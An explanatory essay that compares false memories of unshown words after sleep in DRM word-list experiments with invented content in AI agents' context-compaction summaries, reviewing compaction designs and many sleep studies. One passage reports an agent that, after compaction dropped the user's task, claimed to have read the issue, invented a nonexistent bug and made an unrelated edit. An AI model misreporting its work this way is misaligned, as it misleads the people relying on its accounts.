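# Sleep-Enhanced False Memories and Invented Content in AI Context Summaries

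## What false memories, sleep consolidation and context summaries are

A false memory is a memory of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. Psychologists can produce small, harmless ones by giving people lists of related words, and some of their experiments suggest that a night's sleep makes the error more common. A similar-looking error occurs in AI agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to work through a task. On a long task, the record of the agent's work outgrows what the model can read at once. Usually, a model then writes a summary to replace the older part of the record. Some of the content in these summaries has no source in the record.

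In both sleep-enhanced false memories and invented content in AI context summaries, a long experience becomes a short account that includes a plausible detail that was not in the experience. This resemblance is easy to see, but how deep it goes is harder to judge and depends on how the two processes work.

### The word-list test

The standard laboratory method for studying false memories is the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) test. The experimenter starts from a word such as *doctor* and collects the words that people most readily associate with it. The first eight on the doctor list are *nurse, sick, lawyer, medicine, health, hospital, dentist* and *physician*. *Doctor* is not on the list. Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure, because it sums up the list and people tend to remember it as if it had been there.

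A participant sees or hears the words one at a time, often going through a dozen or more lists in a sitting, and then takes a memory test. In free recall, the participant writes down every word they remember, in any order. In recognition, the experimenter shows a mixture of old and new words, with the critical lures among the new ones, and the participant marks each as old or new. Errors are in a sense easier to make in recognition, because the participant only has to accept a lure the experimenter supplies, whereas in free recall they have to come up with *doctor* unaided. Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023), in *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*, used only free recall, reasoning that sleep tends to affect it more than it affects recognition.

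Researchers sort the answers in a free recall test into three groups. Suppose someone who studied the doctor list writes *nurse, hospital, sick, doctor* and *gentle*. The first three words are correct answers, or veridical recall. *Doctor* is the critical lure. *Gentle* is an intrusion, a word that is neither studied nor a lure. Mak and colleagues give it as an example of a word someone could recall because of its link with *nurse*.

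Counting intrusions separately from lures helps distinguish false memory from loose guessing. A participant who writes down anything that comes to mind will produce *doctor* more often than a cautious one, which reflects a difference in caution more than in memory. That participant will also write many stray words, which raises the intrusion count. Many lures with few intrusions are harder to attribute to loose guessing, although a participant who has noticed the list's theme could still guess its missing word.

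The method comes from James Deese's 1959 study of the wrong words that people produce in immediate recall. People reliably recalled the missing word after some lists but hardly ever after others. Few psychologists followed this up until Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott returned to his lists in 1995. In their first experiment, participants heard lists of twelve words, recalled each list straight afterwards, and produced the critical lure 40% of the time. In a second experiment, with a larger set of lists, the rate was 55%, and on a later recognition test participants accepted the lures about as often as words that had been on the lists.

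These rates depend heavily on the lists. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists that were all built to produce the error. For some, 60% or more of the subjects falsely remembered the missing word, while others were much less effective. A rate of false recall therefore means little unless the lists are known. The effect itself is reliable. Mak and colleagues list replications across age groups and languages, with different ways of presenting the words, and after delays from a few minutes to 60 days. Psychologists still disagree about the cause, mainly over whether people store the meaning of a list separately from its words or whether studying the words brings *doctor* to mind.

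Writing *doctor* after a list of medical words is a much smaller error than remembering an event that never took place, and the test alone is weak evidence about false memories of events. Its advantage is that the experimenter knows exactly which words the participant saw, so it is clear which answers are false.

### What sleep has to do with it

Consolidation is the process by which the brain stabilises and reorganises new memories. It also happens during waking hours, but sleep seems to favour it, and there are two main ideas about why. One is that the sleeping brain replays recent experience in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that helps form new memories, and that this replay helps build longer-lasting memories in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The other is that sleep mostly protects new memories, because a sleeping person takes in very little that could interfere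 with them. Both would explain why people remember pairs of words better after a night's sleep than after a day awake, which Mak and colleagues count among the most robust findings in memory research. Their own experiment was not meant to choose between the two. Better memory for word pairs also does not show what sleep does to a word that the person never saw, since consolidation might strengthen memory for the exact words of a list or for its gist, the general meaning that the words share.

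### How an agent runs out of room

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this limit affects Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the model instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or read a file. Codex carries out the request, appends the output to everything that came before and calls the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds, and the input grows with each one.

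*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks Codex to fix an error in a file. The agent reads the file, changes a line and runs the tests, whose output is so long that the accumulated record exceeds the limit. Part of the record must be removed before the next call. That part might be the user's original request, the reasoning behind the fix, or the details of which tests failed, but the agent needs all three.

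Compaction means replacing an agent's older history with something shorter. Some systems keep certain original messages and drop the rest. Others call a model, known as the compactor, to write a summary. The compactor is commonly the same model that runs the agent. Tirmazi and colleagues report that Codex and Google's Gemini CLI rely on summaries, while Anthropic's Claude Code first tries measures that take less computation, such as cutting down large tool outputs, before it resorts to a summary.

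The full transcript usually stays in storage, but making a fresh summary from it for every new query would be expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues consider a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history and a summary of 100,000 tokens. At the prices of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, reading the history costs \$8 and writing the summary costs \$5, and generating the text takes about 26 minutes. Most agents therefore carry the old summary forward instead of going back to the transcript.

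Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, set out one round of this in a compact notation. Four things go into the compactor *C* at round *t*:

- *P*, the fixed instructions, including the task, which the system never compresses;
- *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, the previous summary, which is empty the first time;
- *H*<sub>*t*</sub>, the history that has built up since the last round;
- *R*<sub>*t*</sub>, the latest exchange, which the agent keeps word for word.

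A new summary comes out:

*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = *C*(*P*, *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *H*<sub>*t*</sub>, *R*<sub>*t*</sub>)

The agent then continues from *P*, *M*<sub>*t*</sub> and *R*<sub>*t*</sub>, without the old summary and the history since then in the model's input. Details vary between systems (Codex-style summarisation, for instance, also keeps the user's past instructions), but most build each new summary from the previous one. From the second round on, the compactor works from the previous summary instead of the early history, so a mistake in the first summary becomes source material for the second. The agent then has an inherited memory, which is a record of earlier events that it acts on but can no longer check against the full history.

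### What developers request from a compactor

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, reprint the compaction instruction from Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex. It is about sixty words long and goes in after the history, as a final message from the user. The developers tell the model to write a handoff summary for another model that will resume the task, and to be concise. They want four things in it:

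- the progress so far and the key decisions;
- important context, constraints and user preferences;
- what remains to be done, as clear next steps;
- any critical data, examples or references needed to continue.

The compactor can take progress and critical data from the history, but it has to work out the next steps itself unless the agent had already written a plan. Any steps it works out then appear in the same document as the facts, and the instruction doesn't require the compactor to separate observation from inference.

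Codex is typical in this respect. Min and Chen collected 29 published compaction prompts from agent systems and found that 21 include instructions to record decisions or next steps. Eighteen cover decisions and seventeen cover remaining work. OpenClaw, another widely used agent system, requires sections headed "Decisions", "Open TODOs" and "Pending user asks", as well as sections for constraints and for exact identifiers such as file paths and dates. Min and Chen left out Claude Code because Anthropic has not published its prompt.

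It is less clear how often Codex itself still uses the sixty-word instruction. According to Bolin, an early version applied written instructions when the user typed a command, but Codex now automatically calls a service on OpenAI's servers, which returns an encrypted item instead of readable text. Tirmazi and colleagues, who worked from version 0.125.0, describe a fixed prompt and a summary written by whatever model the agent is using. Both routes may exist, and the user's setup may determine which one Codex uses. Outsiders cannot check an encrypted item for invented content, so the evidence on such content comes from systems whose summaries people can read.

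### Losing something and adding something

OpenAI's *Prompting*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes compaction as summarising what is relevant and "discarding less relevant details". Some loss is therefore intended, but it becomes a failure when a discarded detail turns out to matter. In the example from Tirmazi and colleagues, this would happen if the summary kept the decision about the fix but left out the failed tests. Such an omission corresponds to a participant failing to recall a studied word.

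A false addition is a different failure, in which the summary records something that did not happen. Min and Chen describe an agent that had to total the money a user had sent to roommates. The compactor recorded \$531.00 for one roommate, which did not match the transactions the agent had retrieved, and the agent used that figure in the final sum. In a word-list test, a remembered lure or an intrusion is a false addition.

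A good deal of the text in context summaries is neither a faithful record nor a false one. Min and Chen call a summary entry unsupported when no earlier summary and no output from the agent's tools or environment establishes it. Most plans that a compactor writes are unsupported, and many are sensible. The term describes an entry's provenance, the record of where its information came from, so an unsupported entry may be correct, and an entry with a real source may still misread it.

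Omissions and additions need separate checks. To find omissions, one checks whether each important fact in the history appears in the summary, and to find additions, whether each entry in the summary appears in the history. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. A participant who writes down only the words he is sure of will avoid most lures but also leave out some studied words, and a system that deletes every doubtful entry from a summary may delete some accurate ones.

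Omitting text during compaction can also lead an agent to invent content later. Yang and colleagues describe a coding session in which a program compacted the history by selecting original text to keep, without writing a summary. It dropped the 9,116-character message that contained the user's task and kept a 215-character preamble by the agent. The agent then claimed to have read the issue, made up a different problem (a bug in a reset command that did not exist), spent some twenty steps looking for files that were not there, and finished with an unrelated edit. The invention happened after compaction, but someone who saw only the final edit might well have blamed a bad summary.

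Is an invented line in an agent's summary the same kind of error as falsely recalling the word *doctor* after a night's sleep, or do the two only look alike? If any memory that condenses past events will sometimes add false details, how far should an agent trust a memory it inherited and cannot check?

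## How a word that was never shown comes to be recalled, and what sleep could change

Two theories dominate research on why people recall *doctor* after studying a list of medical words that doesn't include it. Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the error to the kinds of memory people store, while the activation/monitoring framework attributes it to the links between words and how people check what comes to mind. In both theories, one process brings the unshown word, or lure, to mind and another can block it. Sleep might strengthen either process, so psychologists who agree on the cause of the error can still disagree about whether sleep should increase or reduce it.

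### Fuzzy-trace theory

According to fuzzy-trace theory, a person who studies the doctor list stores two kinds of memory trace. A verbatim trace holds surface details, such as the fact that *nurse* appeared and its font or the voice that spoke it. A gist trace holds what the words mean and how they relate, roughly that they all concern medical care. People store the two in parallel, but verbatim traces generally fade faster.

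At the test, a person may retrieve the gist trace, the verbatim trace, or both, depending on what has survived and what cues the test offers. Retrieving the gist helps with studied words such as *nurse* and *hospital*, which fit the theme. It can also produce the lure, *doctor*, which fits just as well, because the gist doesn't include which words appeared. Someone who retrieves verbatim traces, vividly remembering *dentist* and *physician* on the screen, gets those words right and has grounds for rejecting *doctor*, which comes with no such memory.

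Because of these different rates of fading, people should lose studied words faster than they lose the lure. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, a systematic review, contrasts this prediction with associative theories, on which memory for studied words and lures could follow similar courses. The prediction matters for sleep research because sleep experiments need a delay of some hours between study and test. If the theory is right, memory shifts towards gist over those hours even in people who stay awake, and any effect of sleep is in addition to that shift.

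### The activation/monitoring framework

The activation/monitoring framework treats each word a person knows as a node in a network. Two nodes are closer together when one word is more likely to make people think of the other, which researchers measure by asking for the first word that comes to mind. *How gist and association affect false memory* describes how reading a word activates its node and how some of that activation spreads to connected nodes, with more going to closer ones. *Nurse*, *sick* and the other words on the list each add activation to *doctor*, even though *doctor* never appears.

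The best predictor of false recall is the strength of the links from the list words to the lure, according to *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, a review of research on different kinds of list. Activation seems to spread along these links automatically, since the review cites studies in which people made the error even when their attention was divided or when they had worked with the words without trying to learn them.

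By the time of the test, many words have been active, and the person has to judge which were on the list and which only came to mind. This judgment is called source monitoring. People look for signs that a word really appeared, such as a memory of how it looked or what they thought when they read it, and reject words that lack such signs. A false memory therefore occurs only if the lure becomes active and monitoring fails to reject it. Monitoring takes effort, and people make fewer errors when the experimenter explicitly warns them about the illusion. But someone who rejects every word that lacks remembered detail will also reject some studied words.

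Monitoring also fails when people seem to remember details of the lure. In the experiments in *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults*, people reported consciously remembering the lures, rather than just finding them familiar, about as often as they did for words they had studied. Psychologists call this experience phantom recollection. So how vivid a memory feels is a poor test of whether the event happened.

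It is hard to choose between the two theories. Mak and colleagues judge that both can account for nearly all the findings from DRM experiments, and *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory* treats them as compatible. Intrusions, the other wrong words people write, may help distinguish them. Someone who remembers only that the list was medical might write *clinic* but has no particular reason to write *gentle*. Activation could lead to either word, since *gentle* is linked to *nurse*. Intrusions can therefore show how far a person's memory has strayed from the theme and whether anything is limiting that drift.

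### Sleep as a way of extracting what memories share

DRM errors can arise during study, consolidation or the test. A night's sleep between study and test most plausibly acts on consolidation, but neither theory was designed with sleep in mind. Mak and colleagues list four possibilities under fuzzy-trace theory: sleep could strengthen both traces equally, both but unequally, only the verbatim trace, or only the gist trace. Stronger verbatim traces should help people suppress the lure, and a stronger gist trace should make the lure more likely to be recalled, but the theory doesn't predict which effect sleep would have.

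According to the information-overlap-to-abstract (iOtA) model, sleep strengthens what related memories share while their individual details fade. Lewis, Knoblich and Poe (2018), in *How Memory Replay in Sleep Boosts Creative Problem-Solving*, illustrate it with birthday parties. During slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, the brain replays memories of several parties close together in time. Neurons that fire together strengthen their connections, and the neurons that fire in every replay are those for the parties' shared features, such as cake, presents and balloons. Meanwhile, ordinary forgetting and the weakening of connections wear away the details of each party. The person keeps a general idea of what happens at birthday parties but may no longer remember any one of them well.

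Applied to a DRM list, the iOtA model implies that sleep strengthens whatever *nurse*, *sick* and *hospital* have in common. Mak and colleagues take this common element to be the lure, so they interpret the model as predicting more false memories after sleep than after the same time awake. The model is much less informative about the studied words.

Lewis and her colleagues are more cautious about this application. In most experiments on how sleep helps people extract rules, the general pattern is present in almost every trial, so it can be replayed. *Doctor* was never on the list, so they think the DRM test is unlikely to measure the same mechanism. This objection is serious because replaying the studied words would strengthen their shared medical theme, but the particular word *doctor* has to come from what the person already knew.

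One explanation is that the participant may have thought of the word while studying. Wernette and Fenn (2023) raise this possibility in *Consolidation without intention* for lists whose words are ordered from most to least closely linked to the lure. If *doctor* comes to mind during study, the brain can consolidate that experience, and the participant later mistakes the thought for a word they saw. On this account, the lure is in memory before the person falls asleep, and sleep only makes it last.

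Models also differ on when the gist forms. In iOtA, the brain builds it during the night. In other models, people generalise at retrieval from the individual memories they still have, and sleep helps them generalise only if it has also strengthened those memories. Mak and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two apart. If people generalise at the test, then remembering more words from the doctor list should make them more likely to produce *doctor*, and sleep should strengthen that link. If sleep has already built a separate gist, producing *doctor* should depend less on how many of the list words a person can recall.

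### Sleep as a way of spreading activation

Another proposal, which fits the activation/monitoring framework, is that activation might travel further through the network during sleep, partly because the senses deliver so little new input. Some researchers give a special role to rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreaming. Lewis and colleagues cite work in which REM sleep let the activation of one idea reach more distant related ideas, but Mak and colleagues note evidence to the contrary.

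If the proposal is right, more activation reaches *doctor* or stays there overnight, and false recall rises. iOtA also predicts more false recall of *doctor*, but the two accounts differ on other words. iOtA concerns only what the studied words share, while spreading activation should also reach words linked to a single list item. If activation does spread this way, intrusions such as *gentle* should become more common unless monitoring improves as well.

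The framework does not specify whether sleep increases the total activation in the network or spreads a fixed amount more thinly. An increase should benefit the studied words too, while thinner spreading would leave them no better remembered than after a day awake, and perhaps worse.

If the REM version is right, a full night's sleep should have more effect than a short nap, because REM sleep is concentrated in the later part of the night. For this reason, Newbury and Monaghan (2018) compared naps with overnight sleep in their meta-analysis, *When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation*.

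### Sleep as a way of rejecting the lure

Some researchers expect the opposite result. Fenn, Gallo and colleagues (2009), in *Reduced false memory after sleep*, found that people accepted fewer unstudied words after sleep than after an equal time awake. Their explanation, as Mak and colleagues report it, is that sleep preserves the sensory details of studied words, which helps people distinguish them from a lure such as *doctor*.

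Lo, Sim and Chee (2014), in *Sleep Reduces False Memory in Healthy Older Adults*, studied fourteen older people and reached a similar conclusion, but explained it in nearly the opposite way. They drew on the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which holds that the sleeping brain prunes connections built up during the day. They proposed that sleep removes the peripheral details of a studied word and makes what remains easier to retrieve, which helps people suppress the word that was not on the list. Fenn's group and Lo's group thus disagree about what happens to sensory detail overnight, and a memory test alone cannot settle this because either change would have the same effect on people's answers.

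Fenn and colleagues found no change in how well people recognised the studied words, which is a difficulty for both explanations. If sleep cuts errors by improving memory for those words, one might expect people to recognise more of them. The explanation could still be right, because someone can recognise the same number of words while remembering each in more detail, but the test did not directly measure that detail.

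Sleep could also reduce errors without improving memory, by making people more cautious. In *Sleep-dependent Reductions in Reality-monitoring Errors Arise From More Conservative Decision Criteria*, Westerberg, Hawkins and Rendon (2018) had participants read words and imagine the things they named, and showed pictures alongside half of the words. Two hours later, participants who had napped were less likely to say they had seen pictures they had only imagined, which the researchers attributed to a stricter standard for answering yes. The same shift could lower the number of lures that people accept in a DRM test, though this study did not use one.

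The table shows what each account predicts after sleep, compared with an equal period awake. It largely follows the analysis by Mak and colleagues and splits fuzzy-trace theory according to which traces sleep strengthens.

| Account | Studied words | Lures | Intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy-trace theory, if sleep strengthens only verbatim traces | More | Fewer | Fewer |
| Fuzzy-trace theory, if sleep strengthens only gist traces | More | More | More, especially words that fit the theme |
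| Fuzzy-trace theory, if sleep strengthens both | More | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Activation/monitoring framework, if sleep spreads activation further | No clear prediction | More | More, unless monitoring also improves |
| Information-overlap-to-abstract model (iOtA) | No clear prediction | More | No clear prediction |
| Better memory for studied words helps people reject lures (Fenn's and Lo's groups) | More | Fewer | Fewer |

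Recall of studied words does little to separate the accounts, since none of them clearly predicts a loss. Recall of lures separates them better, but several accounts could explain a rise in lures alone. Intrusions are the most useful measure to add. More lures together with fewer intrusions would be hard to explain by a single change, because whatever makes *doctor* more likely to be recalled should do the same for other related words. Something would also have to be suppressing those other words.

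### Why the length of the list should matter

Longer lists produce more false recall and false recognition even when sleep plays no part, because each extra word adds to the gist or sends more activation to the lure. Newbury and Monaghan infer that sleep should have its clearest effect with short lists. After fifteen related words, the lure is already strong in everyone, including people who then stay awake, and any further activation during sleep is hard to detect. After a shorter list the lure is weaker, so sleep can strengthen it more. Mak and colleagues point to a related idea, that sleep favours weakly learned memories because these most need stabilising.

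The benefit cannot keep growing as lists get shorter, because lists of about three words produce almost no false recall for sleep to increase. Wernette and Fenn propose another lower limit. In one experiment, they scattered the words of several lists in random order. Participants still formed some gist memory, but sleep did not strengthen it, and the researchers suggest it may have been too weak to consolidate. Because a researcher can attribute a missing sleep effect to a lure that was either too strong or too weak, the idea is testable only if someone specifies the middle range of lure strength in advance.

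Under the rejection accounts, sleep could even be more likely to reduce false memories after long lists, because people who stay awake after studying a long list make many errors, which leaves more for better monitoring to remove. If sleep strengthens both the lure and the means of rejecting it, its effect could therefore change direction with list length.

### Why the type of test should matter

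According to Newbury and Monaghan, seeing *doctor* in a recognition test gives participants cues for monitoring that free recall does not. Since sleep appears to improve source monitoring, they expect it to help people reject lures more in recognition than in recall. Wernette and Fenn similarly suggest that people rely on gist traces in recall, especially after they have listed the words that come easily, but can check each word against verbatim traces in recognition.

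Wernette and Fenn add that recall and recognition studies follow much the same procedure until the test, so there is little reason to think that people learn or consolidate the lists differently. If they don't, sleep could have the same effect on memory in both kinds of study and still appear to raise false memories on one test and lower them on the other. The type of test may not be the only factor, however. People who work with words without expecting a test have little reason to store details about where each word came from, and they may rely on the gist even in recognition.

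Mak and colleagues doubt that sleep has opposite effects on false recall and false recognition. Many DRM experiments that did not involve sleep have tested other factors, from list length to personality, and they know of none that increased one kind of false memory while reducing the other. Sleep would have to be an exception, and they suspect that the early reports of fewer false recognitions after sleep, at least in young adults, are unreliable.

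## What the sleep experiments found

Most experiments on sleep and false memory follow the same plan. One group studies DRM lists at about nine in the evening, sleeps, and takes a memory test at about nine the next morning. Another group studies at nine in the morning and takes the test that evening, after a day awake. Both groups wait twelve hours, but the different times of day could themselves affect the results. Some experimenters therefore add control groups that study and take the test in one sitting, either in the morning or in the evening.

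### More false recall after sleep

In *The Role of Sleep in False Memory Formation*, Payne, Schacter and colleagues (2009) played students eight lists of twelve words. Students who slept recalled an average of 3.6 of the eight lures (45%), and students who stayed awake recalled 2.9 (36%). The sleepers wrote no more intrusions than the others (5.6 against 6.2), so looser guessing probably doesn't explain the difference. They also recalled 39% more studied words (21.9 against 15.7), compared with 24% more lures, so a night's sleep improved recall in general and did not favour the false words.

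The same researchers found a different result in an experiment with naps. Nappers recalled 4.3 lures and people who stayed awake recalled 2.9, while both groups recalled about 26 studied words. Payne and colleagues concluded that sleep can sometimes promote false memories over true ones, and suggested that the less accurate memories may ultimately be more useful. The blog Cognitive Convolutions (2010) puts the sample at 101 students from Merrimack College and 84 from Harvard. If this second-hand count is right, the study is one of the larger ones in the field.

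McKeon, Pace-Schott and Spencer (2012), in *Interaction of Sleep and Emotional Content on the Production of False Memories*, found a bigger difference with far fewer people. Fifteen students slept and fifteen stayed awake after hearing ten lists of ten words, with half the lists on unpleasant themes. On average, the sleepers recalled 2.27 of the ten lures and the others recalled 0.8. The sleepers also recalled 6.5 more studied words, though sleep improved recall only for the neutral lists. The two groups wrote similar numbers of intrusions.

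This study has some weaknesses. The students chose their groups to fit their schedules, so the groups may have differed from the start. In the wake group, 73% recalled no lure at all, which makes a comparison of averages fragile. When McKeon and colleagues adjusted for how many studied words each person recalled, the gap in lures was no longer statistically significant. The p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if sleep made no difference, was 0.078, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Some of the extra false recall may therefore have come with better recall in general.

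Diekelmann, Born and Wagner (2010) found no overall effect of sleep on false recall, but they found an increase among people who remembered the lists poorly. According to figures compiled by Newbury and Monaghan, poor performers recalled 2.86 of eight lures after sleep and 1.00 after a day awake, while good performers recalled 1.64 after sleep and 2.27 after a day awake. This fits the idea that sleep benefits weak memories most. However, the researchers sorted people by the number of studied words they recalled minus their intrusions, and sleep can change both numbers. Sleep may have moved some people from the poor category to the good one, in which case the sleep and wake groups within each category were not comparable.

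### Less false recognition, and the effect of being tired

Early recognition tests suggested that sleep reduces false memories rather than increasing them. In three experiments with fifteen-word lists, Fenn and colleagues found that people who had slept accepted 69%, 74% and 63% of the lures, compared with 76%, 86% and 73% for people who had stayed awake. The sleepers also accepted fewer unrelated new words in every experiment. In the third, their acceptance rate was ten percentage points lower for both lures and unrelated words, which is consistent with a general reluctance to say yes. But that reluctance doesn't fully explain the second experiment, where the gap was twelve points for lures and four for unrelated words, and the sleepers recognised the studied words just as well.

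The fourteen older people whom Lo's group tested accepted 73% of lures after sleep and 87% after staying awake. But they also accepted about half of the unrelated words in both conditions, so they either remembered the lists badly or said yes too easily. In a later recognition experiment that tested young and older adults in the same design, sleep increased false recognition in the young and reduced it in the old. According to the experiment's statistical model, the increase came from gist and the reduction from better memory for exact words. By the model's estimates, young adults were also more inclined than older ones to guess that they had studied a word after sleep, so guessing may explain part of the age difference.

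Deng and Lu (2022), in *Sleep Modulates Emotional Effect on False Memory*, tested 24 Chinese students, half of whom slept. Sleep made no difference for neutral lists, where the sleepers accepted 68% of the lures and the others 65%. For lists on negative themes, the sleepers accepted 68% and the others 85%. Each group had only twelve people, and everyone studied the negative lists last.

All these comparisons depend on how tired the people who stayed awake are when they take the test. *Sleep Loss Produces False Memories* (Diekelmann, Landolt and colleagues, 2008) separated the effect of sleep after learning from the effect of tiredness at the test. In the first experiment, people who had stayed up all night accepted 88% of the lures the next morning, compared with 77% for people who had slept and 75% for people who had spent an ordinary day awake. The daytime group shows that sleep made little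 difference and that the sleepless night raised the rate. Comparing only the two overnight groups would make it look as if sleep reduced false memories.

Further experiments supported that reading. In one, everyone slept on the first night, and only some stayed up on the second. The sleep-deprived participants accepted 86% of the lures and the rested ones 76%. In another, only some people slept on the first night, but everyone slept on the second, and both groups accepted 80%. Finally, the researchers kept everyone awake overnight and gave some of them 200 mg of caffeine an hour before the test. Those who had caffeine accepted 74% of the lures, against 83% for those who had a placebo. The extra false memories after sleep loss therefore seem to arise at the test, because caffeine taken after learning removed them. The sleep-deprived participants were no more confident in their errors than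 anyone else.

### What the experiments show together

Newbury and Monaghan's meta-analysis pooled 13 experiments with 596 participants. They measured the effect of sleep with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. For lures, the overall effect was *g* = 0.129, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.282 to 0.539, which includes a modest reduction, no effect and a moderate increase. For studied words, the effect was 0.159, with an interval from −0.088 to 0.406.

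An average this close to zero could mean that sleep does nothing or that its effects cancel out. The results varied far more between experiments than chance would predict (*Q* = 63.2, against an expected value of about 12). Newbury and Monaghan tested whether this variation was related to the type of test, the number of lists, the number of words per list, spoken or written presentation, emotional content, or the use of naps or nights. Only the number of words per list had a clear effect (p < 0.001). Sleep increased false memories strongly with ten words per list (*g* = 0.920), had a smaller and uncertain effect with twelve (0.315), and reduced them with fifteen (−0.495). The type of test fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). Sleep increased false recall (*g* = 0.606) but did not reliably change false recognition (−0.150).

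This agrees with the prediction that short lists leave more room for sleep to strengthen the lure. But the finding rests on few experiments, as the table below shows with figures Newbury and Monaghan compiled. The table includes two experiments from Monaghan's laboratory in which sleep increased false recognition (Monaghan and colleagues, 2017; Shaw and Monaghan, 2017) and one by Newbury and Monaghan.

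| Words per list | Experiment | Test | Lures after sleep | Lures after wake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | McKeon and colleagues | Recall | 23% | 8% |
| 10 | Monaghan and colleagues | Recognition | 73% | 57% |
| 10 | Shaw and Monaghan (nap) | Recognition | 74% | 62% |
| 12 | Payne and colleagues, experiment 1 | Recall | 45% | 36% |
| 12 | Payne and colleagues, experiment 3 (nap) | Recall | 54% | 36% |
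| 12 | Diekelmann, Born and Wagner, poor performers | Recall | 36% | 13% |
| 12 | Diekelmann, Born and Wagner, good performers | Recall | 21% | 28% |
| 12 | Newbury and Monaghan | Recognition | 59% | 63% |
| 15 | Fenn and colleagues, experiment 1 | Recognition | 69% | 76% |
| 15 | Fenn and colleagues, experiment 2 | Recognition | 74% | 86% |
| 15 | Fenn and colleagues, experiment 3 | Recognition | 63% | 73% |
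| 15 | Diekelmann and colleagues (2008), experiment 1 | Recognition | 77% | 75% |
| 15 | Lo's group (older adults) | Recognition | 73% | 87% |

Every recall experiment used lists of ten or twelve words, and only recognition experiments used fifteen, so the effects of list length and type of test are hard to separate. Newbury and Monaghan analyzed the recognition experiments alone and found that list length still mattered. But both short-list recognition experiments came from one laboratory, and three of the five long-list ones came from Fenn's laboratory, so differences in materials or procedure between laboratories could produce the same pattern.

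The result for studied words is less reliable than the result for lures. The table behind the meta-analysis gives standard deviations of 0.92, 0.64 and 0.64 for the proportion of studied words that Fenn's sleepers recognised, but the standard deviation of a proportion cannot exceed about 0.5. An inflated standard deviation makes the difference between groups look smaller than it was.

Small samples are a problem throughout these experiments. Mak and colleagues put the median group at about 28 people and estimate that at least 65 per group are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. The effect of sleep on lures is probably smaller than half a standard deviation. Small studies often miss real effects, and those that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

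### The registered report

Mak and colleagues designed their experiment to settle the question. It was a registered report, meaning peer reviewers approved the methods and analysis plan before the researchers collected any data. They recruited people aged 18 to 25 in the UK through an online platform and randomly assigned them to groups. Of the 534 who finished, they excluded 46 for reasons set in advance, such as drinking alcohol between the two sessions, napping or failing attention checks, which left 488.

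Each participant saw twenty lists of eight words, one word at a time for a second each. Two groups then spent ten minutes typing every word they could remember, one in the morning and one in the evening. The sleep and wake groups did the same about twelve hours after studying. The table shows the average number of lures (out of 20) and studied words (out of 160) that each group recalled.

| Group | Studied | Took the test | Lures | Studied words | Intrusions |
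|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, morning (124 people) | Morning | Morning | 2.41 | 21.18 | 4.67 |
| Immediate, evening (124) | Evening | Evening | 2.69 | 24.36 | 5.62 |
| Sleep (120) | Evening | Next morning | 2.73 | 17.33 | 6.78 |
| Wake (120) | Morning | Same evening | 2.51 | 13.41 | 10.10 |

Sleepers recalled more studied words and wrote fewer intrusions than people who had stayed awake. Participants tested in the evening produced more intrusions even without a delay, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that people have heard and read more words by evening, and that these interfere with the studied ones. But the gap between the sleep and wake groups was larger than this time-of-day effect, so sleep itself also appears to reduce intrusions.

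The result for lures depended on whether the analysis adjusted for intrusions. The plan was to adjust if the groups differed in intrusions. They did, and the adjusted analysis showed more lures after sleep than after wake (p = 0.045). Without the adjustment, the difference was not significant (p = 0.293). The raw numbers were 2.73 after sleep and 2.51 after wake, a gap of about a fifth of a word over twenty lists.

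There is a good argument for adjusting for intrusions, because they partly reflect loose guessing. People who wrote more intrusions also recalled more lures, so the wake group's extra intrusions probably came with some extra lures. If intrusions measured only guessing, the adjustment would isolate the effect of sleep on lure recall.

But the groups did not differ in how much they wrote overall. The sleepers gave 26.83 answers and the others 26.01, so the sleepers were not withholding answers. Sleep also seems to have lowered the number of intrusions, perhaps by helping people reject words that were not on the lists. If it did, adjusting for intrusions removes part of sleep's effect, and the adjusted analysis only tests whether sleepers recall more lures than wakeful people who wrote the same number of intrusions. To know whether a night's sleep makes a person more likely to write *doctor*,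 we need the raw numbers, which give no clear sign that it does.

Mak and colleagues also compared each person's lures with their intrusions. The median ratio was 0.61 lures per intrusion after sleep and 0.30 after wake (p = 0.002), and they describe the sleepers' errors as more "gist-like". A larger share of the sleepers' errors were the theme words of lists, but this doesn't mean they wrote more theme words, because the ratio also rises when intrusions fall. Dividing the average lures by the average intrusions gives 0.40 for the sleep group and 0.25 for the wake group. If the wake group had kept its average of 2.51 lures but written only as many intrusions as the sleepers, its figure would have been 0.37, so about four-fifths of the difference comes from fewer intrusions. Lures made up about 10% of everything people wrote in both groups.

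A further analysis made the result for lures look even weaker. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and here a value below 1 favours no effect. The Bayes factor for lures was 0.077, or about 13 to 1 against an effect, in the comparison that tested whether sleep mattered beyond time of day, and 0.002 in the direct comparison of the sleep and wake groups. Mak and colleagues had planned this analysis to supplement their main tests and were surprised that the two disagreed.

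Part of the disagreement comes from the method, which approximates the Bayes factor from each model's Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises a model for each term it adds:

Bayes factor = *e*<sup>(BIC without effect − BIC with effect)/2</sup>

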